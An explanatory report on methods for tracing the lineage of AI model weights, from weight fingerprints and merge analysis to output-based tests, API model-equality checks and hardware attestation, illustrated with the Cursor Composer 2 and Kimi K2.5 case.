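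Only a very large test would narrow the range much. Bin Adil and Aamir had planned for 300 pairs. Even if all 300 were unrelated and the program made no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 29,000 false flags across the hub. To be reasonably sure of fewer than 100, they would need about 87,000 unrelated pairs without an error. Around 420 models could supply that many pairs, but each would have to come from a separate training run, and relatively few developers train large models from scratch.

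There is even less evidence on how many derivatives the program misses. It identified all 13 that it was tested on, but with so small a sample, it could still be missing as many as one in five ordinary derivatives. The publishers of those 13 models had also openly named the parent. An uploader avoiding a ban could add layers, choose a format that the program can't read or disguise the weights.

Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. At two minutes per model, 1,000 ordinary computers could fingerprint the whole hub in about four days. Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that users were adding over 100,000 models a month. About five computers running continuously could fingerprint that many. A hub could work faster by reading the models from its own disks.

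A hub could therefore reasonably use modelDNA as a first step to pick out files for closer examination, but the present evidence doesn't justify removing models automatically. Bin Adil and Aamir take a similar view of their results, which the program labels "statistically consistent with derivation" and never proof.

### Finding the ingredients of a merge

Merges are harder to trace because they have several parents. They are also common among language models, where Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as frequent as among vision models. Bin Adil and Aamir show that a merge's fingerprint can reveal each parent's share. The program reads the same positions in every model, so if a merge is 70 per cent one model and 30 per cent another, its fingerprint is a mix of theirs in the same proportion.

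The following example has two parents and three sampled positions. The merge used 30 per cent of the second parent, and the last number was rounded when it was stored.

| Position | First parent | Second parent | Merge | Distance moved towards the second parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 30% |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.28 | 40% |

The positions disagree slightly, so the program looks for the single share that fits them all best. It uses least squares, which picks the share that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If a, b and y stand for the numbers in the first parent, the second parent and the merge, the second parent's share is

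α = Σ (yᵢ − aᵢ)(bᵢ − aᵢ) / Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)²

The top line adds to 0.003 + 0.012 + 0.001 = 0.016 and the bottom line to 0.0525, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.305. The rounded third position has little influence because the parents barely differ there. With about half a million positions in each table, errors of this kind mostly cancel out.

The formula works with differences between the parents because the parents are nearly identical. People usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model, and these have cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. Fitting the two shares separately would mean distinguishing two almost equal lists of numbers, so tiny errors would produce very different shares. Requiring the shares to add up to one removes what the parents have in common and leaves only the changes that each fine-tune made.

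Subtracting the base would also help when no models have been merged. If an authority banned one fine-tune of Mistral-7B, an ordinary lineage test would flag every other fine-tune of Mistral-7B too, because they all closely resemble it. To tell them apart, the hub would have to compare what each one changed in the base model.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges whose makers had published the recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The program's estimates of the proportions in the attention tables were off by at most 0.048. Monarch-7B combines three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

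However, the program confirmed only NeuralPipe as a merge. An extra parent always improves the fit a little by chance, so the program requires a mixture to remove at least 30 per cent of the error left by the best single parent. NeuralPipe's mixture removed 78 per cent, but Monarch's removed only 22 per cent, partly because Monarch's maker had used a merging method that randomly discards some of each parent's changes. A threshold low enough to confirm Monarch would also confirm some ordinary fine-tunes, which can reach about 25 per cent.

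The user also has to tell the program which parents to consider. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it only the more distant ancestors of AlphaMonarch-7B, it assigned a share of 0.44 to one of them. When they added Monarch-7B, the true parent, it assigned the entire share to that model. A hub looking for merges of a banned model would know one possible parent but would have to guess the others.

A merged model's high similarity to a parent doesn't show how much of it came from that parent. In a 2024 paper, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of vision models in equal parts and then fine-tuned the results. One set of merges had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 with the first parent's family and 0.192 with the second's, probably because the first parent's weights were larger and dominated the average. A least-squares estimate of each parent's share is therefore a better basis for any rule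 about merges. A regulator would still have to decide how much of a banned model is too much, and 10 per cent of the weights may not carry 10 per cent of a dangerous ability.

### Reconstructing family trees

modelDNA starts from a list of known base models. Horwitz and colleagues had earlier tried to recover the whole family tree of a collection, with no list to start from. Their 2024 method first measures the distance between every two models' weights, since fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its parent, and uses the distances to sort the models into families.

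Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis to infer which of two related models is the parent, because distance can't show this. Kurtosis is higher when a few weights lie far from the rest. It is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. The numbers −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −2, 0, 0 and 2 have a kurtosis of 2. In their experiments, kurtosis rose during general training and fell during fine-tuning, so in a family of fine-tunes the model with the highest kurtosis is probably the original. The method then finds the tree with the smallest total distance between parents and children, adding a penalty for each link whose direction contradicts the kurtosis pattern.

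The method got 94 per cent of the links right on 105 vision models, in five families, that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. It also recovered all but one of the links among five versions of Stable Diffusion. But it did much worse when Horwitz and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, compared it with a new method on three larger families from the hub.

| Family | Correct parents, 2024 method | Correct parents, 2025 method |
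|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

Most of the improvement came from rules about how people use the hub. A quantized copy is almost as close to its parent's other children as the parent is, so the older method often misidentified the copy as the parent. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.4 per cent of quantized models had no children of their own, and the new method assumes that none do. Without this rule, its accuracy on the Llama family would have fallen from 80 to 37 per cent. The new method also relies on upload dates instead of kurtosis, assuming that parents appear on the hub before their children, which was true of 99.7 per cent of documented pairs.

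A hub searching for derivatives of a banned model could also use the dates. It could skip nearly every repository created before the model's release, which would reduce the work and the number of false flags. It would still have to watch for old repositories whose owners had replaced the files.

Getting one parent in five wrong would be a serious flaw in a public record of who made what, but it matters less for enforcing a ban. A model placed under the wrong sibling is still in the right family, and the hub could then compare it directly with the banned model. Undocumented merges are a bigger problem because the 2025 method can't identify them or their parents from the weights. The method's accuracy figures also come from families whose uploaders had declared the parents, and uploaders with a reason to hide a parent may have different habits.

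## Which lineage tests survive altered weights

A direct comparison of two weight files, like modelDNA's, assumes that the number at a given position has the same role in both. This is usually true after fine-tuning, which normally leaves every number in its place. But two files can store the same network in a different order, for example when conversion to GGUF rearranges some of a model's rows. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) proposes a lineage test that still works after some of these rearrangements, without undoing them.

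### Two neurons in a different order

Much of a language model consists of feed-forward blocks, which contain thousands of neurons. A simple neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Its outgoing weights set how much it contributes to each of the block's outputs. A tiny block with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs might have these weights:

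| Neuron | Weights on inputs 1 and 2 | Weights on outputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| B | 3, −1 | 1, −2 |

If both inputs are 1, neuron A passes on 1 + 2 = 3 and neuron B passes on 3 − 1 = 2. Output 1 is then 3 + 2 = 5, and output 2 is 3 − 4 = −1.

Suppose someone saves the same block with neuron B listed first. The outputs are still 5 and −1, because the order in which the neurons' contributions are added doesn't matter. But the list of weights in the file changes from 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, −1, 1, −2 to 3, −1, 1, −2, 1, 2, 1, 1. The cosine similarity of the two lists is zero, as if the models were unrelated. Doubling neuron A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also changes the file but not the outputs, at least for neurons of this simple type.

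One remedy is to match the corresponding neurons and put them back in order before comparing. Thakur and Khoury instead compare a quantity that doesn't depend on the order. For each input and output, they multiply the two weights on the path through each neuron and add the products. From input 1 to output 1, the path through A gives 1 × 1 and the path through B gives 3 × 1, for a total of 4.

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
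|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 4 | 1 |
| To output 2 | −5 | 4 |

This table is an invariant, meaning it stays the same when someone reorders the neurons, or doubles one weight on a path and halves the other.

### From the invariant to a score

The table of path totals is the matrix product M = W_out W_in, where W_in and W_out are a block's tables of incoming and outgoing weights. In Llama 2 7B, M is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

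Thakur and Khoury can't compare these tables directly, because training gives them all a common feature. In most language models, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. During training, the diagonal of M, which links each input to the output in the same position, comes to stand out from the rest, even in unrelated models. A test based only on the diagonal's strength did worse than chance at recognising related models.

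They therefore subtract the average of the diagonal from each number on it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example the average is 4, so the remainder R contains 0, 1, −5 and 0. They then match each block of model A with a block of model B, and average the cosine similarities of the remainders over all L blocks:

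S(A, B) = (1/L) Σ cos(Rₗᴬ, Rₗᴮ)

A copy scores 1 and an unrelated model scores close to 0. On small language models, subtracting the diagonal cut the average score between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The test already separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly without this step, so the subtraction only widened the margin.

The checker sets a threshold by comparing the reference model with several independently trained models of the same shape. A suspect counts as related if it scores higher than all of them.

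### What the test recognised

Thakur and Khoury trained eight small GPT-2-type language models, of about 30 million weights each, on a collection of simple stories. They made fine-tuned, pruned and quantized versions of each, and trained fresh models to imitate them. They kept three of the eight originals for the final test, which gave 21 pairs with a common ancestor and 24 without.

Quantized copies scored at least 0.999 against their parents, and fine-tuned copies at least 0.980. Pruned copies, with 30 to 70 per cent of their weights set to zero, scored at least 0.855. No independent or distilled model scored above 0.004. The scores perfectly separated the copies from the other models, but the fine-tuning was mild, with just one more pass through the same kind of stories.

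Plain cosine similarity also separated these pairs perfectly, so the new score is useful only when somebody has rearranged the weights. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons in the feed-forward blocks of fine-tunes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with seven or eight billion weights. Plain cosine similarity fell by between 0.93 and 0.99, while their score changed by less than one ten-millionth. Restoring the neurons' order before comparing the models worked just as well in their experiments, but took 388 milliseconds per pair of small models, compared with 5 for their score.

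They also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same shape. Three were known descendants, and the other seven came from developers who had trained their own weights.

| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Descendant | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 7B | Descendant | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Descendant | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA (two versions), Amber, Baichuan (two versions), InternLM, Yi | Independent | 0.0004 or less |

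The test classified all ten correctly. CodeLlama's score is much lower because Meta trained it on a further 500 billion tokens, but it is still more than 800 times the highest score of an independent model.

Seven independent models are too few to show that the risk of a false accusation is small. Even if a suspect outscores all seven, this procedure can't give a p-value below one in eight. The simulations in *Independence Tests for Language Models* avoid this limit because they don't require independent models.

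Thakur and Khoury's test also works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so it can't compare Llama 2 7B with a version with some layers removed. Nor can it show which of two related models came first. They tested rearrangements only inside the feed-forward blocks. They tested merges on much smaller networks, where the score rose with the share of weights taken from the reference model.

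### Singular values

Singular values, the measures of stretching that modelDNA also uses, allow comparisons between models of different shapes. Reordering the rows or columns of a table doesn't change them. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, take one feed-forward table from each layer and convert its largest singular values into shares pᵢ that add up to one. They then calculate

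f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which can be read as the number of directions that matter. Two equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Averaging f over eight groups of layers turns any model into eight numbers, whatever its depth, and the score is the squared correlation between two models' numbers.

This worked well on a first set of 29 model pairs. A version of Mistral-7B cut from 32 layers to 26 scored 0.920 against the original, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.229. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 caught 90 per cent of the related models but also flagged 4.4 per cent of the unrelated ones. At that rate, there would be nearly 130,000 false flags across Hugging Face.

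Reducing a model to a short curve discards a lot of information, and curves from unrelated models can look alike. Chen and colleagues ran HonestAGI's layer-deviation test on 27 pairs of independently developed models. Five pairs scored above the 0.927 that HonestAGI had reported for Pangu and Qwen, and one of them, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, reached 0.956. This seriously weakens the case against Huawei, because it suggests that such a score isn't rare among unrelated models.

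Chen and colleagues' own curve records the square root of the sum of the squared singular values in each layer. For a table whose weights average zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so the method is closely related to HonestAGI's. But it also covers the feed-forward tables, and it gave better results, with independent pairs scoring at most 0.622 and pairs with a common base at least 0.997. The score stayed at 1.000 after 4-bit quantization, pruning of up to 30 per cent of the weights, and a merge.

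A different measure, which compares the main directions themselves, estimates how much a derivative has changed. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on more data. However, 4-bit quantization of another model lowered it to 0.357, so a low value doesn't show that a model has been retrained.

Another method, *SELF* (2025), combines singular values with eigenvalues, a related property of square tables. The distance it measured between Llama 2 7B and a fine-tuned copy stayed small even after fine-tuning badly damaged the copy's performance.

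### HuRef and comparisons of running models

HuRef, from 2024, was an earlier attempt to find invariants in language models. It combines attention and feed-forward weights with the numbers a model uses to represent individual tokens, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). When Tang and colleagues tested it on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, it recognised 93.9 per cent of the related pairs and misidentified none of the unrelated ones.

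HuRef still works after a model's weights are rearranged, but not after long further training. It gave a score of 0.463 for a Chinese version of Llama 2 trained on 13 billion more tokens. For CodeLlama, which was trained further still, the score was 0.018, barely above the average of 0.003 for unrelated models.

Other methods run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers each model computes internally. REEF, for example, uses 200 prompts and builds a table for each model showing how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts. It then compares the two tables. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the result, because the rows and columns stand for prompts.

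REEF recognised all of Tang and colleagues' related pairs, but it also scored all 672 unrelated pairs above its threshold of 0.5. A statistical bias explains part of this. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per prompt, even two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, which fell to 0.001 after Tang and colleagues corrected the formula. Seven independently trained models still averaged 0.69 after the correction, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Models trained on similar text seem to organise it in similar ways.

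Even with the corrected formula, Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly closer to the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674). A threshold high enough to reject Qwen2.5-7B would therefore also reject the fine-tuned version.

*FNF* (2026) found the same weakness in this measure, which gave ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B a score of 0.907. Its own method is based on which groups of neurons are active together. It detected the common origin of Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B, the lengthened model that modelDNA had failed to match with a parent.

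Tang and colleagues' solution is to measure how far each layer moves the activations. If hₗ is the list of activations entering layer l, the main quantity is

ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

where ‖h‖ means the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squares. Reordering a list doesn't change its length: (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. They add the change in ρ from one layer to the next and the total distance from the starting point, and compare these values for 200 prompts. With a threshold of 0.5, the test classified all 770 pairs correctly.

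The fingerprints are small enough that a registry could easily store thousands. One for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, takes up 0.14 MB. But the design depends on keeping the prompts secret, and a host needs them to run the test. An authority would have to trust every host with the prompts or do the testing itself.

### How easily each kind of derivative escapes

The table lists the measured scores, with a dash where the studies don't give a usable figure. The singular-value scores come from He and colleagues, who used different models, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. The last row matters most, because a score is evidence of descent only if it is well above what unrelated models get.

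| Alteration | Plain cosine | Thakur and Khoury's score | HuRef | Singular values | REEF | Layer movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Training on 500 billion more tokens | 0.533 | 0.336 | 0.018 | – | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Pruning that keeps the model's shape | – | 0.937 | – | 1.000 | – | – |
| Pruning to a smaller shape | 0.023 | Can't compare | 0.450 | 0.920 | 0.674 | 0.884 |
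| Quantization | – | 0.999 | – | 0.911 | – | 0.880 |
| Merging | – | – | – | – | – | 0.806 |
| Reordering feed-forward neurons | 0.590 | Unchanged | 1.000 | – | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| None (average for unrelated models) | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.728 | 0.248 |

All of these tests except REEF are very likely to detect an ordinary fine-tune. REEF can't reliably tell a fine-tune from an unrelated model. Quantized copies are also easy to recognise if the program can read the file. Plain cosine couldn't handle the GPTQ format, modelDNA can't unpack it, and HuRef gave an unstable result for one GPTQ model.

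Long further training and pruning to a smaller shape hide much more of a model's lineage. When developers cut Llama 2 from seven billion weights to 1.3 billion, plain cosine similarity showed no trace of the parent, and REEF scored 0.674, below its average for unrelated models. Measuring the layers' movement still gave 0.884. A hub could compare weights for most uploads, which takes little compute, and run the model only when that comparison is inconclusive or the weights have an incompatible shape.

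These figures probably overstate how well the tests work, because in each study the people who ran the comparison had also designed one of the methods. Some of the studies also included deliberate attempts to lower the scores. These attempts partly succeeded, but they usually made the model perform somewhat worse.

### Identifiers planted before release

A developer can make a model easier to recognise by planting an identifier in it before release. Some identifiers, often called watermarks, are patterns in the weights. Others are unusual answers to secret questions, which an owner can check without access to the weights.

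*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes an identifier of this second sort, a string of bits that the owner reads from a pattern in the model's answers. Fine-tuning may change some answers, so the bits include an error-correcting code. The simplest such code repeats each bit three times, so if 111 becomes 101, the majority is still 1. The method uses a more efficient code based on the same principle. Nearly all the bits survived fine-tuning on three common instruction datasets, in models from three families. Pruning did more damage, especially when it removed weights at random, but most pruned versions kept enough bits to recover the identifier.

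Other identifiers have survived less well. In *EverTracer* (2025), three of the four kinds of pruning tested cut the share of successful checks to below 30 per cent, although two of them removed only 5 per cent of the model. *EverTracer* still calls the remaining signal strong, because a measure of how well it separated marked from unmarked models stayed above 0.74. At 0.74, however, an unmarked model would look more suspicious than a marked one about a quarter of the time, which is far too often to support an accusation. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of watermarks in image classifiers, not language models, in which none reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning.

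A regulator could require developers to plant an identifier in a model as a condition of registration. The regulator would want the identifier on file before release, since Tang and colleagues note that people can make false ownership claims with some conventional fingerprints. The requirement would not affect models already in circulation or developers who never register.

### Why distillation leaves no trace in the weights

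If a student starts from random weights, the teacher affects it only through the outputs in its training data. Many different sets of weights can produce similar outputs, and even the block with two neurons had several. Training leads the student to one of these sets without favouring the teacher's.

Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored an average of 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than the 0.003 for independent models. The students chose the same next token as their teachers 79 per cent of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with students that imitate their teachers more closely, though there is no obvious reason the weights would then match.

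Two studies appear to show the opposite because they compared a distilled model with the model family it was built from. Both tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs from its own R1. The scores against Qwen models, 0.985 in the study by He and colleagues and 0.999 in the one by Chen and colleagues, therefore reflect the weights it inherited from Qwen and not anything it learned from R1.

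A rule that covers distilled models therefore needs other evidence, such as the developer's training data or records of the queries it sent to the teacher. Tests on outputs might also detect a resemblance, but similar answers alone don't show how a model learned to give them.

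## Cursor's Composer 2 and checks on a model behind an API

Most customers never see the weights of the models they pay for. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model and get text back. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a model it had made from a Chinese developer's weights. The launch announcement didn't mention those weights.

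### How Composer 2's origin came out

Anysphere, which makes the popular AI coding tool Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March. It said it had trained the model through continued pretraining (further training on a large body of text, in this case mostly code) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts. Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

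A developer known as Fynn worked this out within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn ran Cursor's internet traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that records the messages an application sends and receives. One request contained the model's internal name, `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. In that name, `kimi-k2p5-rl` evidently stands for Kimi K2.5 and reinforcement learning, and `0317` is probably March 17, two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

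Fynn found the origin by reading a label, without testing the weights or outputs. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining said the two models' tokenizers matched, but he posted this after the label leaked, and the post has since disappeared. A matching tokenizer is weak evidence anyway, since developers can adopt one without the weights. If Cursor had given the model a different internal name, as Fynn teasingly suggested, customers might still not know its origin.

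Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, acknowledged within hours that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and co-founder Aman Sanger called it a miss not to have mentioned this at the start. In a statement on 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an inference host, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor has since named the base in its own publications, including Rush's post *A technical report on Composer 2*. Moonshot's account implies that Fireworks, which ran the model, could have known its origin all along.

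### How much of the model was still Kimi?

Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest, so Cursor would have used about three times as much as Moonshot. Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same Kimi checkpoint. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the computing for that model at 85 per cent, nearly six times Moonshot's.

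The amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of how much the weights changed. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating attempts, and the weights change only when the training program updates them. Cursor could therefore have done three-quarters of the computing for a model that still closely resembles Kimi.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows more clearly what a lineage test would have to handle. Cursor compared possible base models on its own tests and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor then trained the model further on code, first with passages of 32,000 tokens and then with longer ones. During reinforcement learning, it updated all the weights instead of adding an adapter. It also trained some new layers from scratch to predict several tokens ahead, which makes the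 model faster to run.

The new layers would have no counterpart in Kimi, but the rest of the model probably still corresponds to it. CodeLlama was easy to link to Llama 2 even after training on 500 billion more tokens, so Fireworks, or an auditor with both sets of weights, could probably have confirmed Composer 2's parent by comparing them. Outsiders couldn't make that comparison because Cursor hasn't published Composer 2's weights.

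### What the licence required

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with an extra condition, which a user called Tepix quotes in the forum discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

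Composer 2 is a derivative, so the condition could apply. In a letter to Anysphere, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) said Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers and a million daily users. An average of $400 a month from each business would reach the revenue threshold. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met the requirement at first. Moonshot evidently didn't object, and the partnership may have had its own terms, so there is no good evidence of a breach. But a developer on less friendly terms with those using its model would have had trouble noticing that one of them owed it a credit.

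In a letter dated 29 April, the committees asked Anysphere for records of why it chose Kimi and when it decided to tell customers. They also asked what it would do to show users, in real time, the identity and country of origin of every model handling their data. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that the committees also wrote to Airbnb, although its chief executive had openly said that it used Alibaba's Qwen.

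Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes the committees' later report. Cursor had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The committees recommended banning Chinese-developed models from federal information systems and from work on federal contracts. If such a ban covered models derived from Chinese ones, an agency buying an American product would need to know which model its supplier had started from. If the supplier didn't disclose this, the agency would have to rely on the supplier's word or on whatever it could learn from the model's answers.

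### Fingerprints from the next token

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The most likely tokens, including ones that never appear in an answer, reveal a good deal about how a developer trained the model. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses them as a fingerprint.

Each model gets 250 unfinished pieces of text on subjects such as geography, history, mathematics and code, some in Chinese and other languages. For each text, the model does one forward pass, a single run that produces the probabilities for the next token, and the program keeps the 20 most likely tokens. To compare two models, the program divides the number of tokens that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one, then averages the result over the 250 prompts.

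Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the program keeps only five tokens. One model's list is "Paris", "the", "a", "located" and "Lyon", and another's is "Paris", "the", "a", "home" and "not". The lists share three of seven distinct tokens, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

Words such as "the" are likely after almost any prompt, which raises the score of unrelated models, especially if they share a tokenizer. Wu and colleagues estimate this effect by comparing one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. They do this for 200 random mismatches and subtract the average from the score.

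They then scored 32 open-weight models with known histories to learn what scores to expect. HonestAGI's case against Huawei lacked a good set of such comparisons.

| How the two models are related | Score after correction | Score before correction | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data, without shared weights | 0.35 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 0.33 | 0.39 | 3 |
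| Different sizes within one group of related models | 0.28 | 0.38 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 | 0.37 | 30 |
| Not known to be related | 0.17 | 0.22 | 418 |

The highest average is for three sizes of Pythia, a family of research models that share no weights but were all trained on the same text in the same order. To check whether the developers' other habits explained the result, Wu and colleagues compared Pythia's outputs with those of Cerebras-GPT, which comes from a different organisation and has a different tokenizer but the same training data, the Pile. The two scored 0.35 after correction, against 0.15 for unrelated models. The resemblance between two Pythia models also appeared within the first 1 per cent of training, when they could answer hardly any of the factual prompts.

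This would be useful to someone investigating training data, but it is a problem for someone enforcing a rule about weights, because a high score could mean that a company copied a model or only that it used the same data. The top two rows each average only three pairs, and scores in different rows overlap, so Wu and colleagues offer the averages as reference ranges and advise against using them as thresholds for a verdict on a single pair.

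The table's scores come from a layer near the end of each model, which the program can read only if it has the weights. Comparing the models' final output doesn't require the weights and works slightly better. A pair from the same group of related models outscored a pair from different groups 90 per cent of the time at the output and 86 per cent at the earlier layer. With only the five most likely output tokens, the figure was 87 per cent. An outsider therefore needs an API that returns at least the top five candidates and accepts an unfinished sentence without wrapping it in a chat format. If an API returns only finished text, a tester could approximate the list of candidates by sending each prompt many times, but this would take far more than 250 passes.

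### Would this have found Kimi?

Wu and colleagues' closest test to the Cursor case used five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, starting from Qwen and Llama weights. For each model, they ranked 33 possible relatives. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four.

The fingerprint correctly identified Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, as the base of one DeepSeek model. A guess based on the tokenizer and size would have suggested an ordinary Qwen model. In two of the other cases, the program ranked the Instruct version of the same base above the true base, an understandable mistake. For the smallest model, it ranked Qwen3-0.6B, from a later generation, above the true base.

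Every search also returns a nearest match, even when the true parent is not among the candidates. When Wu and colleagues removed the parent, a relative from the same developer came first in all five cases. When they removed the close relatives too, the top match led the second by less than 1 per cent in four of the five. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the parent is missing, but nobody has tested a threshold for this.

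The 32 models included nothing from Moonshot and nothing with more than 32 billion weights. If someone had added Kimi K2.5 and been able to get the token lists from Composer 2, Kimi might well have ranked first, although Cursor's long training on code could have weakened the match. That result would have been a good reason to ask Cursor about it, but not enough to accuse it of anything, since an earlier Moonshot model or a competitor trained on similar text might have scored almost as well. The leaked label was much more specific because it named the version.

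### Does an API serve the model it names?

Customers of an inference host often want to know only whether the host is running the open-weight model it advertises or a cheaper substitute, such as a heavily quantized copy. TokenPrint isn't well suited to this. An 8-bit copy scored 0.92 against its original, and 4-bit copies scored between 0.82 and 0.85, while two different models, Qwen2.5-32B and its Instruct version, reached 0.81.

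The customer has one advantage here over Cursor's users, which is that the real weights are public. Gao, Liang and Guestrin made use of this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester runs the published weights, collects a set of answers, collects another set from the API for the same prompts, and checks whether both could have come from the same model. Single answers are no help, because a model that picks tokens at random gives different answers to the same prompt. The test looks at whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from one source differ among themselves:

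D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the published weights, y and y′ are answers from the API, k measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average. If the two sources are identical, D differs from zero only by chance.

Suppose a prompt's only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The published model returns "yes" 80 per cent of the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The API returns "yes" half the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.5. An answer from the model and one from the API also match with probability 0.5, so D = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. A tester with only a few answers would have to work out how often chance alone produces a value that large.

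Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a simple string comparison as k. With about ten answers per prompt, their test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting the alterations they tried. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by a single host, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

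That is a large share, but it reflects the market two years ago. A difference also doesn't show what the host did. It may have quantized the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark. Some of these changes are harmless, and a customer might accept them if the host disclosed them. A host that set out to cheat could also pass the test by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. The method can't check a model like Composer 2 at all, because there are no public weights to compare it with.

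### How a server can prove which weights it loaded

A host that wants customers to believe it can offer better evidence than answers. It can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the operator's other software can't read or alter. Intel's version, TDX, isolates a whole virtual machine in this way, as Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, explain. The hardware can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it loaded. A full check would go as follows:

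1. The model's developer or an auditor publishes two hashes, one for the server software and one for the weights.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software as it enters the protected environment and keeps the result where the operator can't change it.
3. That software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the record.
4. The customer's program sends a random number. The hardware signs the record and the number together, with a secret key that only the chip holds.
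5. The customer's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares both hashes with the published ones. It sends the customer's prompt only if everything matches.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old attestation after changing the model. The attestation must also cover the key for the encrypted connection, or the host could show the customer an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

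The hardware directly attests only to the software. The software computes the hash of the weights, so somebody has to read the source code, confirm that it computes the hash correctly, and confirm that the published program was built from that code. The customer also has to trust the chip maker and hope that the operator, which keeps the chip in its own building, hasn't found a way to extract the key.

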